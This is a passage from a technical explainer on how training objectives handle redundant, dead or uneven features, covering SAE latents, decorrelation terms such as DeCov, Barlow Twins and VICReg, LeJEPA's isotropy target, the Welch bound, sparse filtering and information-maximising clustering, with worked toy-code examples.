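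Redundancy also depended on the layer's width. It faded when Nanda and colleagues trained versions of ResNet50 with narrower penultimate layers, and a version with only eight neurons needed more than 90% of its layer. Dropout at several strengths and DeCov, a penalty on correlations between neurons, had surprisingly little effect on redundancy, even though both act on the relations between neurons. Nanda and colleagues suggest that redundancy may be unavoidable once a layer is wide enough.

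Neurons can be redundant in this way without any two being copies. Suppose each of the 2,048 neurons responds to its own random mixture of 100 underlying signals. Almost any 100 neurons, about 5% of the layer, would be enough to recover all the signals, even though the cosine similarity between two mixtures would typically be only about 0.1 in magnitude. A comparison with principal components supports an explanation like this. Above about 20% of the layer, a random set of $k$ neurons did roughly as well as the first $k$ principal components, which capture as much variance as any $k$ dimensions can.

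More recently, Xu, Zhang and Zhou found groups of similar neurons, or condensation, in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet too. It appeared in both the weights and the outputs of the last convolutional layer, with much less in the first layer.

Neurons can repeat a signal without the SAE's latents repeating it. If three neurons always carry the same signal $s$, their activation vector is $(s,s,s)$, which lies along a single direction, so one latent can describe it. A feature spread over a thousand neurons is also a single direction. An SAE can therefore remove much of the redundancy that Nanda and colleagues measured.

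Similar latents are appropriate when the network itself represents similar things separately. For instance, a network might detect dogs by ear shape and also by fur texture, and write the two results in different directions. Both detectors respond to most photographs of dogs, so their latents would have nearly identical rows in the activation matrix. But only the fur detector responds to a photograph that shows only fur, and later layers may use the two signals differently. Merging the latents would lose that distinction. Similar latents are also appropriate for related concepts whose directions overlap, such as two dog breeds.

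A given similarity may therefore come from the network or from the SAE's training, and one way to check is to retrain the SAE from a different random start. The replication of Anthropic's work did this for its cluster of rare latents. It found the same encoder direction each time and interpreted this as a sign that the direction was a real property of the language model. However, Oja's rule shows why this test is not enough on its own. Its units reach the same direction from almost every starting point because they share a rule and a dataset, so a hundred of them would agree across random seeds and still be a hundred copies. Intervening on the network is more informative, because two directions that affect its output differently are not interchangeable, however similar their latents look.

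## What does penalising similarity between features achieve?

The idea that a good code contains little redundancy comes from neuroscience. Barlow (1961) hypothesised that the relays carrying signals from the senses to the brain reduce redundancy. For example, neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so the raw signals from the eye largely repeat one another. As Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021) describe the hypothesis in *Barlow Twins*, sensory processing turns such signals into a *factorial code*, whose components are statistically independent.

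Forty years later, in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) thought he had been right to draw attention to redundancy but had overemphasised compression and saving neurons. Critics argued that the brain adds redundancy, since the visual cortex has many more neurons than the retina has output cells. Simoncelli (2003) replies that this argument usually depends on an assumption about how much neurons can encode. A code can have many units and little redundancy, which is also the aim of an SAE.

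### Decorrelation terms

A decorrelation term is any part of an objective that penalises statistical dependence between pairs of features. One of the simplest is DeCov, which Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*. With $\mu_j$ as the mean activation of feature $j$, it computes every covariance and adds up the squares:

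$$C_{jk} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(A_{ji}-\mu_j)(A_{ki}-\mu_k), \qquad L_{\text{DeCov}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j\neq k} C_{jk}^2 .$$

The sum leaves out $C_{jj}$, the variance of a single feature, because Cogswell and colleagues saw no reason to keep that small.

In the duplicated toy code, every feature is on for half of the examples. Two cat features have covariance 0.25, and a cat feature and a dog feature have covariance −0.25. Each of the six pairs adds its squared covariance, 0.0625, for a total of 0.375. The code with two dead features has only one pair of live features and scores 0.0625. The split code scores about 0.023, and the constant code scores 0.

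The least useful code ranks first because DeCov penalises covariance between features, and constant or dead units have zero covariance with all others. DeCov does penalise copied features, but one way to reduce this penalty is to switch the copies off, which lowers the loss from 0.375 to 0.0625.

Four of the six pairs in the duplicated code consist of a cat feature and a dog feature, so two thirds of its penalty falls on features that exclude each other. This is partly justified with only two concepts, since "not a cat" then means "dog". With more concepts, the penalty on exclusive pairs becomes negligible. For example, with a hundred equally common concepts and two identical features for each, a pair of copies has covariance 0.0099 and an exclusive pair has −0.0001. Exclusive pairs outnumber pairs of copies by 198 to 1 but contribute only about 2% of the total penalty.

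DeCov also gives gradient descent the slope that L1 lacks. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the centred activations of two near copies over the dataset, with covariance $c > 0$. If the activations could move freely, this pair's term would push $h_1$ in the direction $-c\,h_2$ and $h_2$ in the direction $-c\,h_1$. The sum $h_1 + h_2$ would then shrink and the difference $h_1 - h_2$ would grow, so even a small initial difference would be enough to separate the copies. Exact copies have no difference to amplify, so they would shrink together.

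Setting all the weights to zero minimises DeCov, so some other part of the objective has to keep the units active. In the experiments by Cogswell and colleagues, that was usually a classification task with labels. In one experiment, a network had to identify two handwritten digits placed side by side. In the training images, a left digit from 0 to 4 always came with a right digit from 5 to 9, a pattern absent from the test images. Test accuracy on the right digit was 96.75% without DeCov or dropout, 97.39% with dropout and 97.99% with DeCov. The gain was smaller on the left digit, which was harder to predict from the right one. Decorrelation probably helped here because the digits were correlated only in the training data.

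### Dimensional collapse

The lack of a penalty on constant features becomes critical when there are no labels or reconstruction error. Many self-supervised image systems make two distorted versions, or *views*, of each photograph, for example by cropping and recolouring it differently, and train a network to give both views the same output vector, or *embedding*. A network can do this perfectly by ignoring its input and producing the same embedding for every photograph. Researchers call this complete collapse, and it corresponds to the constant code.

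Contrastive methods such as SimCLR prevent complete collapse by also pushing the embeddings of different photographs apart. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) showed that a milder failure remains. After they trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 epochs, several singular values of the covariance matrix of its 128-dimensional embeddings had fallen to zero, so the embeddings occupied only part of the available space. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) describes this dimensional collapse as redundancy between the dimensions. A zero singular value can come from a dead unit, a unit that copies another, or a unit that is an exact combination of others.

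Jing and colleagues found two causes in simplified linear networks. With one layer of weights $W$, training follows

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = WX, \qquad X = \Sigma_{\text{data}} - \Sigma_{\text{aug}},$$

where the two matrices are weighted covariances of the differences between photographs and of the differences between views. If the data term is 1 along some direction and the distortion term is 2, the weights on that direction decay as $e^{-t}$. The network discards whatever the distortions change more than the photographs do.

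The other cause needs at least two layers and can operate even when the distortions are weak. Once the two weight matrices have aligned, their matching singular values $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ follow

$$\frac{d\sigma_1}{dt} = x\,\sigma_1\sigma_2^2, \qquad \frac{d\sigma_2}{dt} = x\,\sigma_2\sigma_1^2,$$

where $x$ is the strength of $X$ along the corresponding direction. If both singular values are half as large, they initially grow an eighth as fast, so directions that start weak fall further behind. This resembles the early alignment of neurons, where differences in growth rate also concentrate the weights in a few directions.

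SimCLR computes its loss on the output of a small extra network, the projector, which it discards after training. Jing and colleagues found that the layer beneath the projector collapsed when they trained without one, but that the collapse occurred mainly in the projector when they included it.

### Barlow Twins and VICReg

Zbontar and colleagues replaced the pushing apart of photographs with a decorrelation term. Their method, Barlow Twins, computes the correlation between output $j$ on one set of views and output $k$ on the other. With outputs $z^A$ and $z^B$ centred over a batch of examples $b$,

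$$\mathcal{C}_{jk} = \frac{\sum_b z^A_{b,j}\,z^B_{b,k}}{\sqrt{\sum_b (z^A_{b,j})^2}\sqrt{\sum_b (z^B_{b,k})^2}}, \qquad L_{\text{BT}} = \sum_j (1-\mathcal{C}_{jj})^2 + \lambda\sum_{j\neq k}\mathcal{C}_{jk}^2 .$$

The target is the identity matrix, which means each output should match across views and be uncorrelated with every other output. Shrinking the outputs lowers DeCov's penalty, but it has no effect here because the objective divides by their size.

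Zbontar and colleagues tested the two parts of the loss by training networks for 300 epochs and fitting a linear classifier to the frozen features. The full loss reached 71.4% accuracy on ImageNet's thousand categories. The diagonal term alone reached 57.3%, and the off-diagonal term alone reached 0.1%, the same as guessing. Decorrelation thus improved accuracy substantially, but only when combined with a term that constrained each feature individually.

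VICReg, by Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), separates the demands into three terms. The invariance term is the mean squared distance between the two views' embeddings. The covariance term is DeCov's sum of squares with a different scale. The variance term is new, and it sets a floor under the spread of each output $z^j$:

$$v(Z) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\max\Big(0,\ \gamma - \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z^j)+\epsilon}\Big).$$

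The variance term penalises an output only while its standard deviation is below $\gamma$, which Bardes and colleagues set to 1. They use the standard deviation rather than the variance because the slope of the variance goes to zero as an output approaches a constant, which is when a strong slope is most needed. VICReg applies the variance and covariance terms to each set of views separately, so two quite different networks can process the two inputs, such as an image and its caption. With a ResNet-50 trained for 1,000 epochs, both methods reached 73.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.5% for a network trained on labels.

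The toy codes show what each term does. The values below assume that both views of a photograph produce the same activations, that undefined correlations are zero, and that covariances are divided by $N$. The floor $\gamma$ is 0.5, the standard deviation of a feature that is on for half of the examples.

| Term | Split | Duplicated | Two dead | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins, diagonal | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
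| Barlow Twins, off-diagonal, before multiplying by λ | 1.33 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| VICReg, variance | 0.07 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| VICReg, covariance | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0 |

Either method can penalise both copies and unused units, but the relative size of the two penalties depends on the weights. Zbontar and colleagues obtained their best results with $\lambda = 0.005$. At that setting, an unused unit adds 1 to the loss and a pair of exact copies adds 0.01.

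The split code has the lowest total under Barlow Twins, and also under VICReg if its two terms have equal weight. Only the requirement that views of the same image have matching embeddings can penalise it. If examples 1 and 2 were two views of one photograph, the split code would place their embeddings at a squared distance of 2, while the duplicated code would make them identical. But cropping and recolouring don't turn one cat into another, so ordinary distortions don't directly favour merging two narrow cat features into one.

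### Uncorrelated features can still depend on each other

Barlow's hypothesis concerned independence, which is stronger than zero correlation. Consider three on-off features with activation rows $(1,1,0,0)$, $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$. Every pair has covariance 0, so DeCov detects no redundancy. But the third feature is on exactly when only one of the other two is on, so it is fully predictable from them. *Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (2024) addresses this limitation in Barlow Twins, whose off-diagonal term compares outputs only in pairs. Predictability minimisation, an older approach to unsupervised learning, trains each unit to be unpredictable from all the others together, so it would detect the third feature's redundancy.

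Two features can be uncorrelated but closely dependent. Suppose the points $(z_1, z_2)$ form an X, with $z_1$ drawn from a standard Gaussian and $z_2$ equal to $z_1$ or $-z_1$ with equal probability. The correlation is zero, but $z_1$ determines the size of $z_2$ exactly. Bardes and colleagues address this by computing their loss on the output of a wide nonlinear network, the expander, with 8,192 output units. They argue that decorrelating the expander's outputs also reduces dependence between the features fed into it. In the X example, an expander that produced $z_1^2$ and $z_2^2$ would have two perfectly correlated outputs, and the covariance term would penalise them. The argument holds only for dependence that the expander turns into correlation between its outputs.

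Decorrelation also does not determine which features the system learns. If the outputs $z$ have identity covariance, then so do the rotated outputs $Rz$ for any rotation $R$, since $R\,I\,R^{\top} = I$. A code with one unit for each concept and a code in which every unit mixes all the concepts can therefore score equally well. According to *Linking V1 receptive field properties to optimal coding principles*, methods that only decorrelate small patches of natural images do not produce the localised, oriented edge detectors found in the visual cortex, whereas independent component analysis does, because it also reduces higher-order dependence.

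### An even spread in every direction

More recent methods set a target for the whole distribution of embeddings. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) argues that the best target is an isotropic Gaussian, which has the same spread in every direction. Part of the argument concerns a linear predictor fitted to the embeddings by least squares. The total variance of its coefficients is proportional to $\sum_k 1/\lambda_k$, where the $\lambda_k$ are the variances of the embeddings along their principal directions. Variances of 1 and 1 give a sum of 2, while variances of 1.8 and 0.2, which have the same total, give about 5.6. An even spread is therefore the safest choice when the prediction task is unknown.

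Testing the shape of a cloud in hundreds of dimensions is hard, so LeJEPA projects the embeddings onto random directions and tests each projection. For a unit vector $a$ and a batch of $N$ embeddings, the statistic is

$$T(a) = N\int \Big|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{\,\mathrm{i}t\,a\cdot z_n} - e^{-t^2/2}\Big|^2 w(t)\,dt .$$

The average inside the bars is the characteristic function of the projected points, which uniquely determines their distribution. $e^{-t^2/2}$ is the characteristic function of a standard Gaussian, and $w$ is a weighting function. The regulariser, SIGReg, averages $T(a)$ over the chosen directions. If the projections match a standard Gaussian in every direction, so does the whole distribution. For the X-shaped data, a projection along one arm of the X puts half of the points at exactly zero, and the test detects this spike. Balestriero and LeCun show that a weaker test,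 which checks only the mean and standard deviation of each projection, turns the method into VICReg when the number of directions is large. *Radial-VCReg* (2026) instead extends VICReg by pushing the distribution of the embedding vectors' lengths towards the one they would have under a Gaussian.

Two recent results count against LeJEPA's version of the target. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, built batches of 256 embeddings that used only 48 of their 64 dimensions, and adjusted each batch to minimise SIGReg. The test accepted every batch as an isotropic Gaussian. It also accepted 90% of the batches that used only 32 dimensions. Testing more directions did not help, because the main problem is sampling noise. The variance of the 48-dimensional data varies around 1 from one direction to another, with a variance of about 0.010. Sampling only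 256 points adds noise with a variance of about 0.008. With 1,024 points the noise falls to about 0.002, and the test correctly rejected the 48-dimensional batches.

These batches were a worst case, but Das and Chaudhari also found that trained LeJEPA encoders used far fewer effective dimensions than they had. They argue that the target is too strict. In an isotropic Gaussian, a vector's length is independent of its direction. But the loss for matching a photograph's views is lowest when ambiguous photographs, whose views disagree most, have short embeddings, and ambiguity varies with an embedding's direction. They therefore regularised lengths and directions separately. On ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 categories, accuracy was 78.9% with SIGReg, 80.0% with their separate terms plus a penalty that enforced independence between length and direction, and 81.0% without that penalty.

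Neither side of this dispute says much about whether individual units match individual concepts. An isotropic Gaussian target looks the same after any rotation, so it favours no set of axes. It also conflicts with population sparsity, because almost every coordinate of a Gaussian vector is nonzero. Most of the evidence is the accuracy of linear classifiers, which can undo any rotation. These methods guard against wasted dimensions, but a system can use all its dimensions without any unit having a clear meaning.

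### Volume as a measure of difference

An objective can also reward the volume that a set of features spans. For unit vectors $d_1,\dots,d_m$, the squared volume is the determinant of the matrix of their inner products. For two vectors at angle $\theta$, it equals $1-\cos^2\theta$, which is 1 for a perpendicular pair, 0.19 at a cosine of 0.9 and 0 for exact copies. Its logarithm falls without limit as the vectors approach each other, so the gradient separating them keeps growing, whereas the gradient of a squared-cosine penalty stays bounded.

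Volume also detects combinations that pairwise cosines don't. For example, the directions for "blue", "square" and "blue square" lie in one plane, so the volume they span is zero.

*Coding-rate reduction* applies this idea to the activation matrix. For $F$ features, $N$ examples and a chosen precision $\varepsilon$, it measures spread as

$$R(A) = \frac{1}{2}\log_2\det\Big(I + \frac{F}{N\varepsilon^2}AA^{\top}\Big).$$

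The method maximises the spread of the whole dataset minus the average spread within groups of examples that belong together. The groups must be supplied separately, for example by labels or by noting which examples came from the same photograph. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and the toy codes rescaled to equal total squared activation, the spread of the whole dataset is highest for the split code, at 2 bits. The duplicated code and the dead-unit code tie, as before, at 1.58 bits, and the constant code has 1.16. Without the rescaling, the duplicated code would beat the split code simply because it has more activity.

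A *determinantal point process* uses volume to choose a subset from a collection, giving each subset $S$ a probability proportional to $\det(L_S)$, where $L_{jk} = q_j q_k \cos(d_j,d_k)$ and $q_j$ is the quality of item $j$. For two items of quality 1, the determinant is 0.19 if their cosine is 0.9 and 1 if they are perpendicular. If the two similar items have quality 3 instead, their determinant rises to about 15. The process therefore discourages near copies but can still select them if their quality is high enough.

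### Keeping only features with novel responses

A system can also avoid copies by refusing to store them. Szerlip, Morse and colleagues (2014) do this in *Unsupervised Feature Learning through Divergent Discriminative Feature Accumulation*. The algorithm gives each candidate feature a signature, which is its list of responses to every training example, or in other words its row of the activation matrix. The novelty of a signature $b$ is its average distance from the $k$ nearest signatures $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ among stored features and current candidates:

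$$\rho(b) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(b,\mu_i).$$

The algorithm stores a candidate if $\rho$ exceeds a threshold. More novel candidates are also more likely to produce mutated offspring, so the search keeps moving away from what it has already found. The algorithm doesn't minimise a reconstruction error or fix the number of features.

Suppose the only stored toy feature is the cat feature $(1,1,0,0)$, with $k=1$ and Euclidean distance. A copy has novelty 0 and cannot enter the collection. A split feature such as $(1,0,0,0)$ has novelty 1, and a dead or constant feature has novelty 1.41. The dog feature is active exactly when the cat feature is inactive, so it has the highest possible novelty, 2, whereas DeCov penalises this relationship. Depending on the threshold, one dead feature and one constant feature may enter the collection, but a second of either kind would have novelty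 0.

This score does not separate useful distinctions from arbitrary ones. A feature that switched on at random over 60,000 images would disagree with any stored on-off feature on about half of them, and so would score as extremely novel. Szerlip and colleagues acknowledge that the number of possible distinctions grows exponentially with the number of examples. To deal with this, they generate candidates using a small auxiliary network that encodes each feature's pattern of weights over the image. Mutations therefore tend to preserve smooth, connected shapes, and the search moves from simple patterns towards complex ones. They report that a classifier built on the collected features rivalled more conventional methods on handwritten digits, but this result depends on the search's bias towards simple patterns as well as on novelty.

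### Concepts that occur together

All of these objectives treat some kind of similarity between features as redundancy, but real concepts are often correlated. Every Siamese is a cat, so an accurate "cat" feature must fire whenever an accurate "Siamese" feature does.

Suppose cats appear in 1% of examples and a tenth of them are Siamese. Accurate features for cats and Siamese cats have covariance $0.001 - 0.01\times 0.001 = 0.00099$. If the cat feature stops firing on Siamese cats, which is called feature absorption, the covariance becomes $-0.009\times 0.001 = -0.000009$, and the squared penalty falls by a factor of about 12,000. A decorrelation term can therefore encourage a "cat" feature to develop a gap that misleads people interpreting it. A variance floor would hardly help, because the feature with the gap varies almost as much as the accurate one. No experiment described here tests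 this effect, but it follows from the covariance formula.

Penalising overlap between feature directions creates a similar problem. If related concepts have overlapping directions in the network under study, forcing the learned directions apart would make them less accurate.

### More directions than dimensions

An SAE dictionary usually has more directions than the space has dimensions, so they cannot all be perpendicular. The *Welch bound* gives the least overlap that is possible. Take $n$ unit vectors in $r$ dimensions, with $n > r$, and let $G$ be the matrix of their inner products. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $n$, and at most $r$ of them are nonzero. The squares of all its entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when the total is shared equally among the $r$ eigenvalues:

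$$\sum_{j,k}G_{jk}^2 = \sum_i \lambda_i^2 \ \geq\ \frac{n^2}{r}.$$

The diagonal accounts for $n$ of this sum. Dividing the rest among the $n(n-1)$ off-diagonal entries gives

$$\text{mean of } \cos^2(d_j,d_k) \ \geq\ \frac{n/r-1}{n-1}.$$

For 8,192 directions in 512 dimensions, the right-hand side is $15/8191 \approx 0.0018$, and its square root is about 0.043. The largest absolute cosine cannot be smaller than the root mean square, so at least one pair has an absolute cosine of about 0.043 or more. Das and Chaudhari use the same inequality to detect collapsed embeddings, because vectors confined to fewer dimensions have to overlap more.

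An overlap of 0.043 is harmless in itself, but the bound shows a weakness in penalties on the average squared cosine. Random directions in 512 dimensions already have a root-mean-square cosine of about 0.044, so such a penalty can improve on them only slightly. Copies can also reach the minimum exactly. If 512 perpendicular directions are each repeated 16 times, every vector has a cosine of 1 with 15 others and 0 with the rest, and the mean square is again $15/8191$. So when a dictionary has more features than dimensions, the average squared cosine can be the same for 16 copies of each direction as for 8,192 well-spread directions.

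The same floor may help explain why DeCov reduced the redundancy that Nanda and colleagues measured in ResNet50 so little. If 2,048 neurons carry mixtures of 100 signals, no penalty can bring the root mean square of their correlations below about 0.1, and random mixtures are already close to that level.

Raising the cosines to a higher power restores the distinction. With fourth powers, the repeated dictionary still averages 0.0018, while random directions average about 0.000011, roughly 160 times less. Penalising each latent's cosine with its closest neighbour also works, since that cosine is 1 for every copy. Orthogonality penalties meant to remove duplicates from SAEs therefore need to concentrate on the closest pairs.

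## How does an objective reward features that cover a dataset evenly?

A penalty on similarity compares features with one another, so it may not penalize a feature that never responds. A *coverage term* is any part of an objective that requires many features to be in use, with activity spread evenly over features and examples. Sparse filtering, which Ngiam and colleagues introduced in 2011, is one of the simplest objectives of this kind. It has no reconstruction error, labels or explicit penalty on pairs of features, and its only setting is the number of features.

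### Sparse filtering step by step

Each feature has a weight vector $w_j$ and responds to example $x_i$ with

$$A_{ji} = \sqrt{(w_j\cdot x_i)^2 + \epsilon}, \qquad \epsilon = 10^{-8},$$

which is almost exactly $|w_j\cdot x_i|$. *Feature normalisation* then divides each row of the activation matrix by its length, and *example normalisation* divides each column of the result by its length:

$$\tilde A_{ji} = \frac{A_{ji}}{\sqrt{\sum_i A_{ji}^2}}, \qquad \hat A_{ji} = \frac{\tilde A_{ji}}{\sqrt{\sum_j \tilde A_{ji}^2}} .$$

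Training adjusts the weights to minimise the sum of all the entries $\hat A_{ji}$.

Feature normalisation gives every row the same sum of squares and so enforces high dispersal. It also makes the length of $w_j$ irrelevant, because halving the weights halves the whole row and normalisation cancels the change. A feature therefore cannot drop out by becoming weaker, as an SAE latent can under an L1 penalty.

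Example normalisation makes the features compete. If two features both respond to an example with strength 5, their normalised values are 0.71 each. If the second response then rises to 12, the values become 0.38 and 0.92. The first feature's normalised value falls although its response has not changed, and the column's sum falls from 1.41 to 1.31. In general, $k$ equally active features give a column sum of $\sqrt{k}$, and the lowest possible sum is 1, for a single active feature. Minimising the total therefore rewards population sparsity.

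In sparse filtering, this competition keeps the features different. Independent component analysis instead uses an orthogonality constraint, which makes it hard to learn more features than the input has dimensions, a limit that sparse filtering doesn't have.

### The cost of the four toy codes

In the split code, every column has one active feature, so the cost is 4. In the duplicated code, each row has length $\sqrt2$, and dividing by that length turns its active entries into 0.71. Every column contains two of these entries and sums to 1.41, so the cost is 5.66.

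In the code with two dead features, the small constant $\epsilon$ gives each dead feature a response of 0.0001 on every example, and feature normalisation scales that row up to length 1. The row becomes $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, as if the feature were uniformly active. Each column then contains 0.71, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, which sum to 1.71, and the total over all four columns is 6.83. The constant code has a total of 8.

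If one feature fired on all four examples and the other three never fired, the loss without feature normalisation would also be 4, because each column would have a single active feature. Feature normalisation makes all four rows flat, which raises the loss to 8.

Gradient descent on this objective can also correct both faults. Suppose the two cat features have normalised rows that start with $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ instead of identical rows. Each cat column now sums to 1.40 instead of 1.41, and the sum keeps falling as the rows grow more different, until each feature fires on only one of the two photographs. A silent feature's flat row is a local maximum of the cost. If the entries of one such row change from 0.5 to $0.5+\delta_i$ while the row keeps its length, the cost changes by about $-0.86\sum_i\delta_i^2$. Exact copies still receive identical gradients, and a feature with zero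 weights receives none, but random starting weights make both cases unlikely.

Copies therefore separate under sparse filtering, but they do so by dividing their concept between them.

### Equal activity without equal counts

Ngiam and colleagues do not optimise lifetime sparsity directly, because they expect it to follow from population sparsity and high dispersal. This holds for on-or-off features, but it can fail when features respond with different strengths. Suppose there are 400 examples and four features, with exactly one feature active on each example. Feature 1 is active on 397 examples, and the other three are active on one example each. Feature normalisation scales each active entry of feature 1 to about 0.05 and the single active entry of each other feature to 1, so all four have the same mean squared activation. Example normalisation then turns every active entry into 1. Apart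 from a small contribution from $\epsilon$, the loss is 400, the same as when each feature is active on 100 examples. The code has population sparsity and high dispersal but lacks lifetime sparsity, because feature 1 is active on 99% of the examples.

In *No more meta-parameter tuning in unsupervised sparse feature learning*, Romero, Radeva and Gatta (2014) raise the same objection in general terms, noting that high dispersal does not guarantee that each feature is active on only a few examples. Sparse filtering heavily penalises features that stay inactive, but its objective depends very little on how many examples each active feature covers.

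### The preference for one feature per example

Zennaro and Chen prove that the cost is lowest when each example activates exactly one feature, although training may settle on a code in which examples activate several. The number of features, which is the only setting the user chooses, determines how finely a minimum-cost code divides the data, and so whether its features represent whole concepts. With two features, one for cats and one for dogs would reach the minimum cost of 4. With four features, the cost can reach 4 only if the cat and dog concepts are split, because every feature needs something to respond to.

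A more serious problem arises when examples have several attributes at once. Suppose the four photographs show a cat indoors, a cat outdoors, a dog indoors and a dog outdoors. A natural code would have features for "cat", "dog", "indoors" and "outdoors":

$$A_{\text{attr}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The attribute code has two active features on every photograph, so its sparse filtering loss is 5.66, the same as the duplicated code's. This loss does not depend on whether the second active feature repeats the first or adds a different fact. Features for the four combinations, such as "cat indoors", would have a loss of only 4. DeCov penalizes the duplicated code more than the attribute code, at 0.375 versus 0.125. A coverage term like sparse filtering's is therefore a poor substitute for a decorrelation term when underlying features combine freely.

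### Decisive on each example, fair on average

An older objective expresses the same two demands through information theory. Bridle, Heading and MacKay, in *Unsupervised Classifiers, Mutual Information and 'Phantom Targets'* (1992), considered networks whose outputs on each example are probabilities $p_i$ that add up to 1. Their criterion is the entropy of average use minus the average entropy per example:

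$$I = H\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i\Big) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i H(p_i).$$

Here $H$ is the entropy used earlier to measure evenness of use, but with natural logarithms. The first entropy is high when the network uses all its outputs equally over the dataset, which Bridle and colleagues call "fairness". The second is low when the network gives one output most of the probability on each example, which they call "decisiveness". The first entropy minus the second is the mutual information between the example and the output.

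Dividing each column of a toy code by its sum turns the column into probabilities. The duplicated code uses its four outputs equally on average, which gives an entropy of $\ln 4 = 1.39$, but it splits each example equally between two outputs, which lowers the objective by $\ln 2 = 0.69$.

| Objective | Split | Duplicated | Two dead | Constant | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse filtering (lower is better) | 4 | 5.66 | 6.83 | 8 | 5.66 |
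| Information (higher is better) | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

Both objectives prefer the split code, but the information objective gives copies and dead units the same score. To see why, suppose we move a fixed share $\alpha$ of one output's probability to a second, unused output on every example. Both entropies rise by the same amount, so their difference stays the same. At $\alpha=0$ the second output is dead, and at $\alpha=0.5$ it is an exact copy. The objective is therefore flat between the two cases, much as L1 is flat between one active latent and two copies that share its activation.

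The information objective penalizes uneven counts more than sparse filtering does. For the 400 examples above, its value is 1.39 when each feature covers 100 examples and 0.05 when one feature covers 397.

A high score on either objective doesn't show that a grouping is sensible, because both scores depend only on the activations. The four photographs can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and a classifier with two outputs gets a perfect score of 0.69 for any of them, even if it puts each cat with a dog. Bridle and colleagues warn that their criterion "does not necessarily lead to useful behavior".

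*Discriminative Clustering by Regularized Information Maximization* (Gomes, Krause and Perona, 2010) adds a penalty on the classifier's complexity to favor simple boundaries between groups over contorted ones. The framework can also include prior assumptions about the groups' relative sizes, which relaxes the requirement that the groups be equal in size.

A linear classifier shows why complexity matters. With two outputs and a score $s = w\cdot x + b$, the entropy of an example is 0.69 on the boundary, where $s=0$, and falls to 0.58 at a score of 1 and 0.19 at a score of 3. Rewarding decisiveness therefore favours boundaries far from any example. But doubling $w$ and $b$ doubles every score without moving the boundary, so a classifier with unlimited weights can appear decisive about almost any division. *Discriminative Entropy Clustering and its Relation to K-means and SVM* (Zhang and Boykov,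 2023) proves that decisiveness maximises the margin around the boundary in linear models, which relates it to support vector machines. The paper also disproves earlier claims that equated the method with k-means, which groups examples around central points.

### A target with equal counts

Romero and colleagues turn the two demands into an explicit target matrix. Exactly one output must be active on each example, and every output must be active equally often over the dataset, so each of the $F$ outputs is active on $N/F$ of the $N$ examples. The target should be the matrix closest to what the network already produces among those that meet these conditions.

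Finding the closest matrix is an assignment problem. The Hungarian method could solve it exactly but would be too slow, so Romero and colleagues use a faster rule. For each example in turn, the rule selects the output with the largest value of $h_j - a_j$, where $h_j$ is the output's response, between 0 and 1, and $a_j$ is an inhibitor. The selected output gets a 1 in the target, and its inhibitor rises by $F/N$ plus a tiny constant. Gradient descent then moves the network's responses towards the target, and the inhibitors reset before the next pass through the data.

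Suppose two outputs respond to four photographs, two of cats followed by two of dogs. Output 1 responds to the cats with 0.9 and 0.8 and to each dog with 0.6. Output 2 responds to each cat with 0.2 and to each dog with 0.4. Without inhibition, output 1 would win every photograph and output 2 would stay unused. Inhibition subtracts 0.5 from an output's value for each photograph it has already won. Output 1 still wins both cats, but this lowers its value on each dog to $0.6 - 1 = -0.4$. Output 2 therefore wins the first dog with 0.4 and the second with $0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1$. The target then trains output 2 to specialise in dogs.

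Romero and colleagues state that the rule satisfies both conditions exactly, but as published it does not guarantee equal counts. If the same dogs come first, each output wins one of them. Output 1 then wins both cats, the second because $0.8 - 1 = -0.2$ is higher than $0.2 - 0.5 = -0.3$, so the final count is three to one. The inhibitor pushes strongly towards equal use but does not impose a fixed quota, whereas some forms of winner-take-all training and balanced clustering do.

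### Early results on images and speech

Most of the direct evidence for these objectives comes from old measurements of classification accuracy. Ngiam and colleagues tested sparse filtering on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten categories with 100,000 unlabelled images and far fewer labelled ones. They learned features from small patches, without labels, and then trained a linear classifier. Sparse filtering reached 53.5% accuracy, compared with 51.5% for k-means and 48.0% for independent component analysis.

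A network with random weights and the same normalisation reached 50.2%, so learning accounted for only 3.3 of sparse filtering's 53.5 points. Much of the rest came from the architecture, the normalisation and the classifier. On a speech task with 39 kinds of sound, sparse filtering scored 75.7%, slightly below the 76.8% of sparse coding, which learns by reconstruction. Sparse filtering was appealing in practice because it was simple and fast, training at least four times faster than sparse coding or independent component analysis on colour patches of 32 by 32 pixels.

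Romero and colleagues later reached 56.6% accuracy on STL-10 with their equal-count target and 1,600 outputs. For comparison, they cite OMP-1, a reconstruction method that also allows one active feature per example but does not equalise how often features are used. It scored 51.8%, or 53.1% after a preprocessing step that decorrelates the pixels. This suggests that equal counts help, but the methods also differ in activation functions and training losses. Accuracy is also a poor guide to how many of the 1,600 features were copies or went unused.

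### What ties the features to the data?

Sparse filtering does not reconstruct its input, so something else must keep its features related to that input. Zennaro and Chen point out that if sparsity were the only goal, a system could map every example to the same code with one active feature, which would be as sparse as possible but carry no information. Feature normalisation rules out this extreme, but a mapping that gives each cat the same code as a dog can still minimise the objective.

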